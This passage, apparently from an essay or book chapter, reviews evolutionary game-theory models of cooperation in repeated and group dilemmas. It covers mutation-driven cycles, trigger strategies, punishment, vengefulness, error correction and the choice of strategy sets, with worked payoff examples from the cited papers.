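Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, modelled unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and tit-for-tat players, who bear a small cost to keep track of their partner. Without mutation, defectors always win eventually, because the cost lets unconditional cooperators replace tit for tat. One-way mutation from any one of the three strategies to any other is enough to produce stable cycles for some costs and mutation rates. The population moves from defection to tit for tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection. In 2005, Imhof and co-authors found the same sequence in finite populations, which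 spent nearly all their time close to tit for tat.

In larger groups, tolerant trigger levels return without the cost. In the group of six, mutation among levels that earn nearly the same payoff is enough to bring them back.

In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak simulated a simplified prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost to give the other player a larger benefit. When mutations were very rare, players cooperated little unless the benefit was more than twice the cost. In a population of 100, a mutation rate of 1 to 3 per cent raised cooperation substantially, even when the benefit was only slightly larger than the cost. Their main conditional strategy was generous tit for tat, which cooperates after the partner has cooperated and sometimes forgives a defection.

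They give two reasons for the improvement. Repeated mutation brings in enough conditional cooperators at once for them to establish themselves among defectors. It also keeps a few defectors in a cooperative population, so conditional cooperators earn strictly more than unconditional ones, which prevents the drift towards tolerance. To test the role of drift, they replaced the unconditional cooperators with a second copy of the unconditional defectors. High levels of cooperation then appeared at every sufficiently low mutation rate.

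Too much mutation, however, sharply reduces cooperation, because the population ends up with so many unconditional cooperators that defectors do well by exploiting them.

The effect of mutation also depends on population size. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated much larger populations whose members play in pairs, and found that cooperation usually breaks down when reciprocators become too lenient. In a population of 100, more mutation made cooperative periods shorter. In populations of 500 and 1,000, it left their length unchanged or increased it, up to a limit, because a diverse set of strategies slowed the drift toward leniency. With 1,000 players, strong selection and a mutation rate between 0.5 and 5 per cent, the population cooperated almost all the time, even when the cost of cooperating was 95 per cent of the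 benefit.

In both pair models, mutation supports cooperation partly by keeping defectors in the population. In the group of six, it also eventually undermines the cooperative phase, because it introduces tolerant players faster than the few defectors remove them.

### Do larger groups cooperate more?

Eriksson and Lindgren compared groups of 3, 5, 7 and 10 with T = 1.2 and a mutation rate of one in ten million. The simulations matched Molander's analysis exactly for groups of three, but departed further from it as groups grew. Cooperation appeared in more separate ranges of P, and these ranges became wider, except for the one above (n − 2)/(n − 1), which shrinks by definition. Groups of ten cooperated more than smaller groups at some payoffs and less at others.

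This contradicts the view that larger groups always make reciprocity harder, and the reason is again the strictest cooperators. With the usual payoffs, Molander's mixture for a group of ten contains 12 per cent s_3 players and 88 per cent unconditional defectors. An s_9 player does worse than a defector only if all nine partners use s_3, which happens in about one group in 240 million. For s_2 in groups of three, the figure is one in four. Selection against the strict strategy that eventually overturns the stable mixture therefore weakens as groups grow. In groups of ten, even one mutation in ten million births adds s_9 players faster than selection removes them.

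But it does so very slowly. Ignoring the other levels, mutation alone would take something like 80 million generations to supply enough s_9 players to tip the population. Eriksson and Lindgren discard the early part of each run, so their averages show where the population ends up but not how long it takes to get there. If strategies pass from parents to children, 80 million generations is far longer than our species has existed. People who copy one another can change strategies much faster, and Tkadlec and colleagues cite experiments in which people try new strategies far more often than models of rare mutation assume.

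The result also depends on the game never ending, which Eriksson and Lindgren name as their main limitation. In the group of six, if the game lasted 1,000 rounds, unrewarded cooperation in the first round would put an s_5 player at a disadvantage nearly thirty times as large as all its other selective disadvantages combined. Mutation at a rate of 0.0001 could then no longer build up enough s_5 players in a population of defectors.

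Errors would do still more damage. Suppose each player in a group of ten s_9 players has a 1 per cent chance of defecting by mistake in any round, so that someone does so in about one round in ten. Each of the other nine then sees only eight others cooperating and stops. The player who made the mistake stops a round later, after seeing nobody else cooperate. Cooperation therefore lasts about ten rounds on average in an infinitely repeated game, whether or not the rule allows players to resume.

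Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012), in *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators*, studied infinitely repeated games in which players make errors. After cooperating, their conditional cooperators are more likely to cooperate again the more of the others cooperated in the last round. After defecting, they cooperate with a fixed probability. The other two types mostly cooperate or mostly defect, whatever the rest of the group does. All three types could coexist in groups of two, three and four, but from a smaller range of starting populations as the groups grew. They found no such equilibrium for groups of five and proved that none exists for very large groups. The model did not include mutation or a range of trigger levels, and coexistence does not imply a high level of cooperation. Still, the result suggests that infinite repetition is not enough to make large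 groups favourable to cooperation when players make errors.

The cycles are also steady only in very large populations. In a follow-up, Eriksson and Lindgren simulated the same group of six with chance in both reproduction and mutation. In a population of 100 million, the cycles looked much as before. With a million, they still occurred but varied in length. With 10,000, the population switched between irregular cycles and longer periods in which three or more strategies coexisted. Chance in reproduction caused almost all of the disruption, and random variation in the number of mutants had little effect at any of these sizes. Smaller populations do not simply return to Molander's mixture, so mutation still matters there, but its effects are much harder to predict.

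Another assumption is that every strategy is equally likely to mutate into every other. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, tried other plausible patterns in a model of reciprocity in pairs and a model of punishment in groups, and found less cooperation in both models. They did not look at trigger levels, where the effect could go either way. If strategies could mutate only to a neighbouring level, defectors would turn into the strictest cooperators more often, which would help a population out of defection, but the strictest cooperators would also turn into defectors more often.

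The ranges of P that favour cooperation lie just below k/(n − 1), so they depend on group size. A value of 0.38 is near the top of an interval for groups of six, which favours cooperation, but near the bottom of the next interval for groups of seven, where Molander's mixture holds. Eriksson and Lindgren infer that stable cooperation would be difficult if group sizes varied within a population. They suggest that players might instead evolve preferences about the size of group they join, so that groups of the most favourable sizes could form.

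## Punishment and vengefulness as evolved threats

Players who stop cooperating hurt everyone in the group, including those who kept cooperating. Suppose a group of ten contains nine s_9 players and one unconditional defector, with the usual payoffs. In the first round the defector earns 1.5 and the others earn 0.89 each. Then the nine stop cooperating, and everybody earns 0.25. This lowers the defector's payoff by 1.25 a round and the nine players' payoffs by 0.64 each, or 5.75 in total. If the nine use s_8 instead, they keep earning 0.89 and the defector keeps earning 1.5, so no trigger level lets them hurt the defector without also hurting one another.

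Sigmund (2007), in *Punish or perish?*, asks whom you should reciprocate with if your group contains one cooperator and one cheater. A fine avoids this problem because it can target only the cheater. In the group of ten, a fine of a little over 0.5 a round would make defection unprofitable while the other nine kept cooperating. But somebody has to impose the fine, which takes effort and may start a fight.

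### Punishing only the defector

Boyd and Richerson's *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992) replaced withdrawal of cooperation with targeted punishment. In each round of the model, group members choose whether to contribute to a public good, and can then give up some of their own payoff to reduce another member's. Some players contribute and punish anyone who doesn't. Others are reluctant cooperators, who defect until somebody punishes them and contribute from then on.

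One punisher can change the behaviour of a whole group, which a single trigger player can't do. Suppose that punishing one person lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.5, and that a punisher joins nine reluctant cooperators. In the first round, the punisher earns 0 instead of 0.25 and loses another 4.5 by punishing the others. Everyone then cooperates, and the punisher earns 1 a round instead of 0.25, so it takes seven more rounds to recover the loss. In a group of a hundred it would take 67, because there are more people to punish while the punisher's gain per round stays the same.

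If the game lasts long enough, punishers can spread when rare, but they can't take over. A second punisher in the group of ten would lose 4 by punishing eight people whom the first is already punishing, and so does better leaving it to the first. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishment as increasing at first but never getting beyond a modest frequency. Boyd and Richerson also left out players who keep defecting however often others punish them. They defended this with evidence that organisms respond to punishment, and acknowledged that leaving these players out was the best case for cooperation.

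People who contribute from the start but never punish, called second-order free riders, do better still because they leave the cost of punishing to others. In a population of punishers, they earn the same as everyone else as long as nobody defects, so their share can drift upwards, as the share of unconditional cooperators does among users of grim trigger. Whenever a few defectors appear, the second-order free riders earn more than the punishers. Eventually too few punishers remain to deter defection.

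Boyd and Richerson answered with a stricter strategy, which they called moralistic. A moralist contributes, punishes those who do not, and also punishes those who fail to punish. Suppose that each punishment lowers its target's payoff by 1.5, and that one of ten moralists declines to punish another who defected by mistake. Declining saves that person 0.5, but they lose 13.5 if the other nine then punish them. Once moralists are common, they can therefore resist both people who don't contribute and people who contribute but don't punish.

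The calculation holds even if the contribution is useless. If the moralists punished anyone who skipped a pointless ritual that lowered payoffs by 3 a round, a member who skipped it would save 3 and lose 13.5. The title of the 1992 paper includes "or anything else" for this reason. Like the folk theorem, the theory can explain almost any custom, so it does not predict cooperation in particular. Boyd and Richerson later argued that competition between groups with different customs favours the useful ones.

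Moralists also cannot spread when they are rare among defectors, since a lone moralist would have to punish everyone. Sigmund argues that adding more levels of punishment does not remove the problem of drift. If nearly everyone contributes and punishes, people who wouldn't punish a non-punisher are rarely exposed, so selection against them is weak. He adds that experiments have found no evidence of this higher-order punishment.

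Henrich and Boyd's solution combines higher-order punishment with a slight tendency to copy whatever most people do. The advantage of shirking shrinks with each further level of punishment, so even weak conformism can outweigh that advantage at some level. But conformism makes it harder for punishment to spread when it is rare.

### Punishing only in company

Sigmund describes experiments in which the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had people play a public goods game with new groupmates in every round. Without punishment, contributions started at slightly over half of what people had and then declined. When players could pay to fine one another, contributions started at close to 60 per cent and rose quickly to almost 100. But average income was usually lower with punishment, because both the fines and the fees for imposing them used up money.

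Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, blame such losses on how most experiments and models set up punishment, with each punisher acting alone and automatically. Anthropologists find instead that people gossip first, and punish only if most of the group considers the punishment legitimate and they expect it to work.

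Their model has two strategies, punisher and nonpunisher. The first period of a group's life has three stages:

1. Punishers signal that they are willing to punish. Signalling has a cost.
2. Everyone chooses whether to contribute. Punishers contribute if at least τ other members have signalled, and nonpunishers do not contribute.
3. If enough members signalled, the punishers jointly punish everyone who did not contribute. Otherwise they do nothing.

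Later periods have no signalling. Both types contribute if the group punished defectors the last time anyone defected, and punishers keep punishing as long as at least τ others punished on that occasion. The number τ works like a trigger level, except that it counts other punishers rather than cooperators. A punisher with τ = 0 would punish even if no one else did.

Each punisher also loses less payoff as more people join in. With the benchmark settings, this loss is inversely proportional to the square of the number of punishers, since a heavily outnumbered target is unlikely to do much harm. If contributing lowers a player's payoff by 1, a lone punisher loses 1.5 by punishing one defector, while each of four punishers loses only 0.09.

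The benchmark group has 18 members and lasts 25 periods on average. A contribution costs 1 and is worth either 2 or 4 to the group, divided equally. Signalling costs 1.5, and so does being punished. If the benefit is 4, τ is 3 and the group contains exactly four punishers, then in the first period signalling costs each punisher 1.5, punishing the other fourteen members costs 1.3, and contributing brings a net loss of 0.1, for a total of 2.9. From then on all 18 members contribute, and each gains 3 per period, apart from the effect of mistakes. The punishers therefore recover their loss in the second period, and the group lasts another 23 periods on average.

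If a group has fewer than four punishers, each loses only the 1.5 used for signalling, whereas an unconditional punisher alone among 17 defectors would lose 25.5 in the first period.

The four punishers do well because, if any one of them were a nonpunisher, the other three would not punish and nobody would contribute. In a group with five or more punishers, any one of them could leave the punishing to the rest. Being a punisher is therefore better than being a nonpunisher only in a group with exactly τ + 1 punishers, just as playing s_k is better than defecting only when exactly k others play it. The population again ends up as a mixture of punishers and nonpunishers, and in randomly formed groups punishers still have to reach a minimum share before they can spread.

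The defectors in Molander's mixture never contribute, but nonpunishers start contributing once they have been punished, because being punished costs more than contributing. Four punishers can therefore keep fourteen other people contributing. After the first period, they only have to punish lapses, since the model assumes that one member in ten fails to contribute in any period. This costs each of the four about 0.16 per period. With τ = 3, groups achieve about two thirds of the gains available at higher thresholds.

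Punishers can also spread from rarity if groupmates are slightly related. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles set relatedness at 0.07, the higher of the two forager estimates mentioned earlier. Punishers with a τ of 1, 2 or 3 can then invade a population of nonpunishers when a contribution is worth 4 to the group, but no punisher can when it is worth only 2. The result also holds for groups of 72 and for lower relatedness, if cooperation is somewhat more productive. Enforcement doesn't become ever stricter, though, because punishers with a high threshold can't invade a population whose punishers have a lower one.

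Two kinds of free rider could still undermine the punishers. Liars signal but don't punish, which gives no advantage if signalling is costly enough, as it is at the model's value of 1.5. Contingent cooperators neither signal nor punish, but they contribute from the first period if enough others have signalled. They replace the nonpunishers because they avoid the initial punishment. Punishers remain about as common as before, because in groups with just enough punishers, cooperation would still end if one of them stopped punishing.

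The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the total cost of punishing a defector falls as more punishers take part. If that cost stayed the same, punishment would be stable only at much higher frequencies. The model also makes it hard for punishers to get started, because group members know nothing about one another at first and must bear a cost to find out who is willing to punish.

The paper's punishers resemble members of Schelling's coalitions who sign up on condition that others do, except that the punishers sign up to punish rather than to cooperate. The paper does not cite Schelling.

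### Anger as a commitment

Punishers in these models follow their strategy, but a person has to want to punish, even when punishing may bring only further losses. Schelling had identified this problem with threats, and in 1987 two economists separately argued that emotions can solve it.

Robert Frank argued in the *American Economic Review* that a selfish person who could choose his own preferences would want a conscience if other people could recognise it. His 1988 book, *Passions within Reason*, applies the argument to anger. Suppose Jones owns a $200 briefcase that Smith would like to steal, and taking Smith to court would cost Jones $300 in lost earnings. If Smith knows Jones cares only about money, he takes the briefcase. If he knows Jones would be furious enough to sue anyway, he leaves it alone, and Jones never loses the $300.

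In the book, Frank cites Schelling on the underlying problem, which Frank calls the commitment problem, and borrows one of his examples. A kidnapper has lost his nerve and wants to release his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises to stay silent, but both know that the victim will have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggests that the victim could give the kidnapper material for blackmail. Frank adds that this would be unnecessary if the kidnapper could see that the victim's conscience would make them keep the promise.

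Jack Hirshleifer made a similar argument in his essay "On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises", which draws on *The Strategy of Conflict* for its analysis of commitment. He argued that anger makes threats credible and gratitude makes promises credible, because the person partly loses control. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma where you move second, gratitude could lead you to return the other player's cooperation even though you would gain more by defecting. Schelling's 1978 paper considered dispositions of this kind.

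Neither argument depends on repeated play, so the emotions, unlike grim trigger, are useful with strangers. But one evolutionary question is why people would be truly vengeful, since those who merely seem vengeful could get the same protection without the losses that come with taking revenge.

### The threshold and the mimics

*Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups* (Friedman and Singh, 2004) models selection on the strength of the desire for revenge. It uses an approach that the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, in which preferences are the inherited trait. People act on their preferences, and those whose actions bring the highest material payoffs leave the most descendants.

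Two people play a trust game. The first can stay out, which gives both 0, or trust the second. The second can then honour the trust, which gives both 1, or cheat, which gives the second player 2 and the first −1. If both players care only about material payoffs, the second would cheat, so the first stays out.

Now let the first player take revenge. Each unit of harm to the cheat costs the avenger c. Inflicting harm h brings the avenger satisfaction worth v × ln h, where v measures vengefulness. The satisfaction affects what people do but not how many descendants they have. The avenger chooses h to maximise

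v ln h − ch,

which gives h = v/c, at a cost of v. The cheat is left with 2 − v/c. This is less than 1, the payoff for honouring the trust, whenever v is greater than c.

If c is 0.5, someone with v = 0.6 inflicts 1.2 units of harm and leaves a cheater with 0.8, so the second player honours the trust. With v = 0.4, the harm is 0.8 and the cheater keeps 1.2, so the threat fails.

This is the source of what Friedman and Singh call the threshold problem. People sometimes have to rely on others whether they want to or not. In their example, someone who meant to stay out twists an ankle and needs help. If the helper cheats, a mildly vengeful person loses fitness by taking revenge, even though the threat of it was too weak to deter the cheating. Each small increase in vengefulness between 0 and 0.5 therefore only reduces fitness. If things go wrong like this 5 per cent of the time, average fitness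 is about 0.9 for people just vengeful enough to deter cheating and about −0.05 for completely unvengeful people. Even so, selection acting on small differences cannot move a population from no vengefulness to the level that deters cheating.

Repeated dealings within a small group offer a way across. Suppose that two people expect to meet again with probability δ, and that trust ends for good after one of them cheats. The second player then honours the trust if

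δ > (c − v)/(2c − v).

With v = 0, the minimum δ is one half, which is the grim trigger condition for these payoffs. With c = 0.5, it falls to one third at v = 0.25 and to one sixth at v = 0.4. Each small increase in vengefulness now deters the partners whose δ was slightly too low before. Revenge also takes less effort in a group, because the victim can tell the others, who then choose other partners.

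Even a vengeful population may fail to cooperate if both players move at once. Friedman and Singh (2003), in an earlier version of the paper, worked out that cooperation then pays only if the share of cooperators exceeds

(1 + 1/v)/(1 + 1/c).

With c = 0.5, this is two thirds for v = 1 and one half for v = 2. The threat of revenge turns the dilemma into a game with what Schelling called dual equilibria, in which people are willing to cooperate if enough others do.

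Another problem for vengeful people is mimicry. Monarch butterflies feed on toxic milkweed, and birds learn to avoid their orange and black markings. Viceroy butterflies have nearly the same markings, which protect them without the toxic diet. In the trust game, someone who looked vengeful but had no taste for revenge would get the same protection without taking the loss that comes with punishing a cheat. Such people would spread until a vengeful appearance no longer frightened anyone. Frank answered that emotions show in ways that are hard to fake, such as blushing. He expected vengeful people and mimics to coexist, since people stop checking carefully once most of those they meet are genuine.

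Friedman and Singh rely on groups instead. Members know one another too well to be fooled for long. Outsiders can't judge individuals, but they can often tell which group someone belongs to and know its reputation. Each member would like to benefit from the group's fierce reputation without having to live up to it. Friedman and Singh therefore assume that groups set a norm for how vengeful members should be and give lower status to those who depart from it. High-status members get first choice of things like home sites and marriage partners. The group has to divide these up anyway, so enforcing the norm this way adds little burden. This moves part of the problem into the group, where they assume that repeated dealings already keep people in line.

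People willing to punish may not need others to recognize them to survive. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Preferences in a Haystack Model*, nobody can observe anyone's preferences, groups form at random, and members meet anonymously within them. People willing to punish can still survive competition with selfish people, but they either dominate the population or vanish, whereas people willing to reward kindness survive only alongside selfish people.

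### When the target hits back

Most of these models let punishers act without fear of revenge, but a person who can be vengeful towards cheats can also be vengeful towards punishers. Two experiments that allowed retaliation, by Laurent Denant-Boemont and colleagues (2007) and by Nikos Nikiforakis (2008), cast doubt on how far punishment raises cooperation.

*Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation* (Wolff, 2012) explains why retaliation might evolve. Groups of three play a repeated public goods game. After contributing, players can punish one another, and those punished can hit back. Retaliators never contribute and always hit back. Punishers stop punishing once someone has hit back, and from then on behave like s_1 players, who cooperate as long as one other player does. A retaliator can therefore hit back in the first round and free-ride for the rest of the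 game.

Suppose that contributing lowers a player's payoff by 1 a round, and that punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by 3. A lone retaliator in a group with two punishers loses 6 from being punished and 2 from punishing them back, while someone who always contributes loses 1 every round. Retaliators can therefore invade a population of punishers if the game lasts more than eight rounds on average. Long games usually help conditional cooperators, but here they also make it worthwhile to retaliate in order to keep defecting.

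Wolff finds that punishers can break up a population of reluctant cooperators by making them contribute, which lets s_1 players spread. The s_1 players then settle into a stable mixture with defecting types. If mutation keeps supplying a few punishers, they also raise cooperation in the mixture by prompting reluctant cooperators to contribute. But punishers can't keep everyone cooperating, because cooperators who never punish gradually replace them.

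David Rand and colleagues (2010) let players punish anyone, including cooperators. In their model, the only evolutionarily stable strategy is to defect and punish everybody else. Wolff objects that people in such a population gain nothing from cooperation and only destroy one another's resources, so living in groups would not be adaptive.

Retaliation is less of a problem in Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model, because punishers act only when there are enough of them, and a target facing four people at once may not dare to hit back. In Wolff's model, numbers don't protect punishers, because hitting back at each one lowers the target's payoff by the same amount however many there are. That is realistic for an anonymous experiment in which everyone pays a fixed price per fine, but less so for a foraging band that confronts a thief together. Even there, retaliation remains a danger if the thief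 has relatives willing to join in, since the punishers may no longer outnumber the other side.

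## Trigger strategies against richer rules

In a group of six, a player who responds only to how many of the others cooperated in the last round has 128 possible rules, each consisting of a first move and a reply to each number of cooperators from 0 to 5. Only seven of these rules belong to the trigger family. Molander's mixtures and Eriksson and Lindgren's cycles come from competition among such families in games without mistakes. Allowing mistakes is a smaller change than allowing richer rules, but it already alters the results considerably.

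### How one mistake spreads

Suppose two players use grim trigger and each has a 1 per cent chance of defecting by mistake in any round. In the round of the first mistake, the player who made it earns 1.5 and the other earns 0. Both then defect in every later round and earn 0.25 each per round. At least one player makes a mistake in about one round in fifty, so mistakes reduce payoffs only a little in short games. With δ = 0.9, each player expects a total discounted payoff of about 8.8, compared with 10 without mistakes. With δ = 0.99, each expects about 50 instead of 100. The loss under grim trigger is therefore greatest in long relationships, where cooperation is easiest to sustain according to the theory of repeated games.

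Two players using tit for tat take turns defecting after a mistake, until a second mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting. In an endless game they spend half their time alternating, a quarter both cooperating and a quarter both defecting, however rare the mistakes are. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) similarly reports that, with fixed rules that respond only to the partner's last move, repetition strongly favours cooperation if nobody errs, but any error rate above zero removes this advantage.

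In a group, one mistake can make players withdraw one after another, from the highest trigger level to the lowest. Take five players with levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, and suppose that anyone who withdraws does so for good. All five cooperate until one of the players at level 4 defects by mistake. The other player at level 4 then sees three cooperators instead of four and withdraws. The player who slipped goes back to cooperating, but now also sees only three cooperators and withdraws a round later. The players at levels 3, 2 and 1 then withdraw in turn, each after seeing one cooperator too few, and five rounds after the slip nobody cooperates. If players can resume cooperating, the two at level 4 take turns defecting and the other three keep cooperating.

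Tolerance delays the collapse of cooperation. The table shows how long a group of ten keeps cooperating on average if all members use the same level of tolerance and each slips 1 per cent of the time. In the last column, an unconditional defector replaces one of the ten.

| Trigger level | Mistakes in one round that end cooperation | Rounds until that happens | Rounds with one unconditional defector |
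|---|---|---|---|
| s_9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| s_8 | 2 | about 230 | 12 |
| s_7 | 3 | about 8,800 | about 290 |

Tolerating one more defector makes cooperation last much longer, but a single free rider permanently uses up that extra tolerance. Players who know only the number of cooperators can't tell a deliberate defector from someone who defected by mistake.

### Starting again together

A pair can recover from a mistake if both players return to cooperation in the same round, as they do under win-stay, lose-shift. A player using this rule repeats the last move after earning T or R and switches after earning P or S. Suppose you defect by mistake against a partner with the same rule. You earn T = 1.5, so you defect again, and your partner earns S = 0, so your partner switches to defecting. In the next round you both defect and earn P = 0.25, so you both switch, and cooperation resumes two rounds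 after the mistake.

Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, found a group version of this rule without choosing it in advance. They included every rule that depends on the total number of contributors in the previous round, which gives 128 rules for a group of five and 4,096 for a group of ten. Their population had 100 members, the game lasted 25 rounds on average, and players did the opposite of what they intended 5 per cent of the time. Mutations were so rare that each new rule either took over or died out before the next one appeared.

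The most successful rule, called all-or-none, is to contribute only after a round in which everybody did the same thing. If one player defects by mistake, the round is mixed, so everyone defects in the next. That round is unanimous, so everyone contributes in the one after. No trigger strategy works this way, because an all-or-none player contributes after a round in which nobody did and defects after one in which nearly everybody did.

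All-or-none also stops the drift towards unconditional cooperation. After a slip, the all-or-none players defect while an unconditional cooperator in their group keeps contributing. Because the rounds stay mixed, the others keep defecting until the cooperator slips too. Mistakes thus break the tie between the two rules, whereas in the trigger family a similar tie lets tolerant players accumulate.

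However, the rule's punishment is mild, lasting only one round. A member of a group of ten who defects once against nine all-or-none players earns 1.5 in that round and 0.25 in the next, instead of 1 in each. Deterring this requires δ to be at least two thirds, compared with 0.4 for grim trigger. If T were above 1.75, one round of punishment would not deter defection at any δ.

Recovery also gets harder as groups grow, because everyone has to act alike for cooperation to restart. With a 1 per cent error rate, a group of ten all-or-none players tries to cooperate in about 90 per cent of rounds, but a group of a hundred does so in 37 per cent. Pinheiro and colleagues found the rule successful in groups of every size from two to ten, but they set the return so that contributors always got back 85 per cent of their own contribution, which made the dilemma mild and kept it from getting worse as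 the group grew. At error rates above about 10 per cent, the successful rules also treated nearly unanimous rounds as unanimous.

All-or-none players can have longer memories and wait for several unanimous rounds before cooperating. According to *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025), they cooperate with each other only if their memories are equally long. The paper proposes a different rule, in which players keep a running total of how consistent their actions have been and compare it with a threshold. Two players with the same threshold can correct mistakes, and cooperation is again highest when the thresholds match. Forgiving rules therefore depend more than simple triggers do on other players using the same rule.

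### Proportional and generous responses

A player can also adjust the response to the number of defectors. Under proportional tit for tat, a player who saw j of the other n − 1 members cooperate cooperates in the next round with probability j/(n − 1). This is equivalent to copying the last move of another member chosen at random. If one member of a cooperating group of ten defects by mistake and there are no further mistakes, the group eventually returns to full cooperation with probability 9/10 and otherwise ends in full defection.

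Proportional tit for tat is one of the zero-determinant strategies, which the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in pairs in 2012. A player using one of them fixes a straight-line relation between payoffs, whatever the others do:

others' average payoff = σ × own payoff + (1 − σ) × b.

Under proportional tit for tat σ is 1, so the player always earns the same as the others on average. An extortionate player sets b at the payoff for mutual defection. If σ is 0.8, the others gain only 0.8 above that level for every 1 that the player gains above it. A generous player sets b at the payoff for mutual cooperation. With the same σ, if the group falls short of that level, the others lose only 0.8 for every 1 that the player loses.

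Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, let extortionate, proportional and generous players compete with unconditional cooperators and defectors in a public goods game. In small groups, generous players could not spread among defectors until extortionate or proportional players had established themselves. Those players could do so because they earn the same as defectors while rare. Generous players then took over, until unconditional cooperators drifted in and allowed defectors to return.

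Generous players were the most common type in groups of fewer than six. In groups of eight, the population settled on defection or extortion. A lone defector does better than the generous players around it if

n > (2 − σ)/(1 − σ),

which is 6 when σ is 0.8. To resist defectors in a group of ten, σ has to be above 0.89, and in a group of a hundred it has to be about 0.99 or more. As the group grows, a generous player can therefore afford to forgive less and less.

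Because five hand-picked rules might have left out something important, Hilbe and colleagues also ran simulations in which mutants could adopt any memory-one strategy. Such a strategy sets a separate chance of cooperating for each combination of the player's own move and the number of others who cooperated in the previous round. Average payoffs still fell as groups grew.

Remembering more rounds helps sustain cooperation, but mainly in small groups. Players with longer memories can punish a rare defection more effectively, so more of the possible cooperative rules can resist invaders. When memory length itself can mutate, memory and cooperation tend to increase together in populations that play in pairs, even if a longer memory lowers a player's payoff. When the whole population plays as one group, memory hardly lengthens and defection remains common. In Nowak's simulations of pairs, players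 who remembered two rounds could sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of 41 and a sucker's payoff of −40, where mutual cooperation gave each player only 1. Mistakes can still harm these richer rules, and in some games efficiency fell once the minimum error rate reached about 1 per cent.

### Indirect invasion

When grim trigger drifts to unconditional cooperation, defectors can invade. The economist Matthijs van Veelen named this kind of process an indirect invasion in 2006. A neutral mutant, which earns the same as the residents, spreads by chance and allows a third strategy to invade that could not have done so alone. Van Veelen proved that every strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is open to indirect invasion if the continuation probability is high enough. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) showed how to construct such an invasion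 path out of any equilibrium.

Unconditional defection can also be invaded. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes how this can happen through two relatives of tit for tat, neither of which is a trigger strategy. The first, a suspicious player, defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Among unconditional defectors it never cooperates, so it earns the same as they do and can become more common by chance. The second cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner. Against a suspicious player it earns nothing in the first round, but both cooperate from the second round on. With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, it expects 9 against a suspicious player and 2.03 against a defector, while defectors and suspicious players earn 2.5 among themselves. It can therefore invade once suspicious players make up about 7 per cent of the population.

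Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) put no limit on the strategies in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* to see how often these invasions happen. They wrote each strategy as a finite automaton, a machine with a set of states. Each state specifies a move and which state comes next after the partner cooperates or defects. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and it never leaves the second. Mutations could add or delete a state, change a state's move or redirect a transition, so repeated mutation could eventually produce any such machine.

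The population swung endlessly between cooperation and defection, and defection was substantially more common. With a small amount of assortment, the effect that relatedness measures, cooperation became common, and the players sustained it with conditional strategies. According to the Max Planck Society's summary, *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012), a lot of repetition can reduce cooperation if assortment is already strong enough to make it very likely, because reciprocal rules can protect defection as well as cooperation from invasion.

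Players in these simulations never make mistakes. Mistakes break many of the payoff ties that neutral mutants depend on, such as the tie between all-or-none and unconditional cooperation. The conclusion about indirect invasion is therefore firmer for error-free players than for people, who do make mistakes.

### The rules a modeller leaves out

Most models cannot include every strategy, and García and Traulsen (2025) argue in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that the choice of which to include often affects the result. The textbook set for two-player games is unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection and tit for tat. Two of the three cooperate, so random mutation alone favours cooperation. When García and Traulsen included all the rules that depend on the partner's last move, cooperation fell modestly but noticeably. One rule that modellers would normally discard, cooperating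 once and then always defecting, could be about as common as unconditional defection.

They recommend including every rule of the same complexity, specifying who can observe and affect whom, and connecting the model to known facts about behaviour. They illustrate the second recommendation with a public goods game with punishment, in which players can also stay out for a fixed payoff. With four strategies, where only contributors punish and only defectors are punished, punishment supports a high level of cooperation. With 24 strategies, where anyone can punish anyone, cooperation collapses. If players who stay out can neither punish nor be punished, nine strategies remain and cooperation returns. The modeller therefore has to decide whether players who stay out can punish those who take part, and vice versa.

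The trigger family fails the first recommendation. In a group of six, six of the seven levels cooperate with one another and the other always defects. If mutation alone determined the mix of strategies, 40 per cent of groups would cooperate fully. Part of the cooperation that Eriksson and Lindgren attribute to mutation may therefore come from their choice of strategies.

Adding a single rule can also overturn Molander's mixture, which is stable only against other trigger levels. In a group of three with the usual payoffs, half the population uses s_1, the other half always defects, and everyone averages 0.5625 a round. Suppose a newcomer cooperates in the first round and after that only if exactly one of the two others cooperated in the previous round. With two s_1 partners, the newcomer sees two cooperators and defects from then on, while the partners keep each other cooperating, so it earns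 1.5 a round. With one s_1 partner and one defector, it keeps cooperating and earns 0.5, and with two defectors it earns 0.25. Its average is 0.6875, so it spreads. After the first round, the newcomer cooperates only where its cooperation keeps somebody else cooperating, which no trigger strategy can do.

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, found a similar weakness in a game where two players can each transfer any part of an endowment to the other, who receives double. A strategy consists of a first transfer and a response to the partner's latest one. In the simplest version, players can match the partner's transfer, always give somewhat more or always give somewhat less. Cooperation then evolves and lasts under a wide range of conditions.

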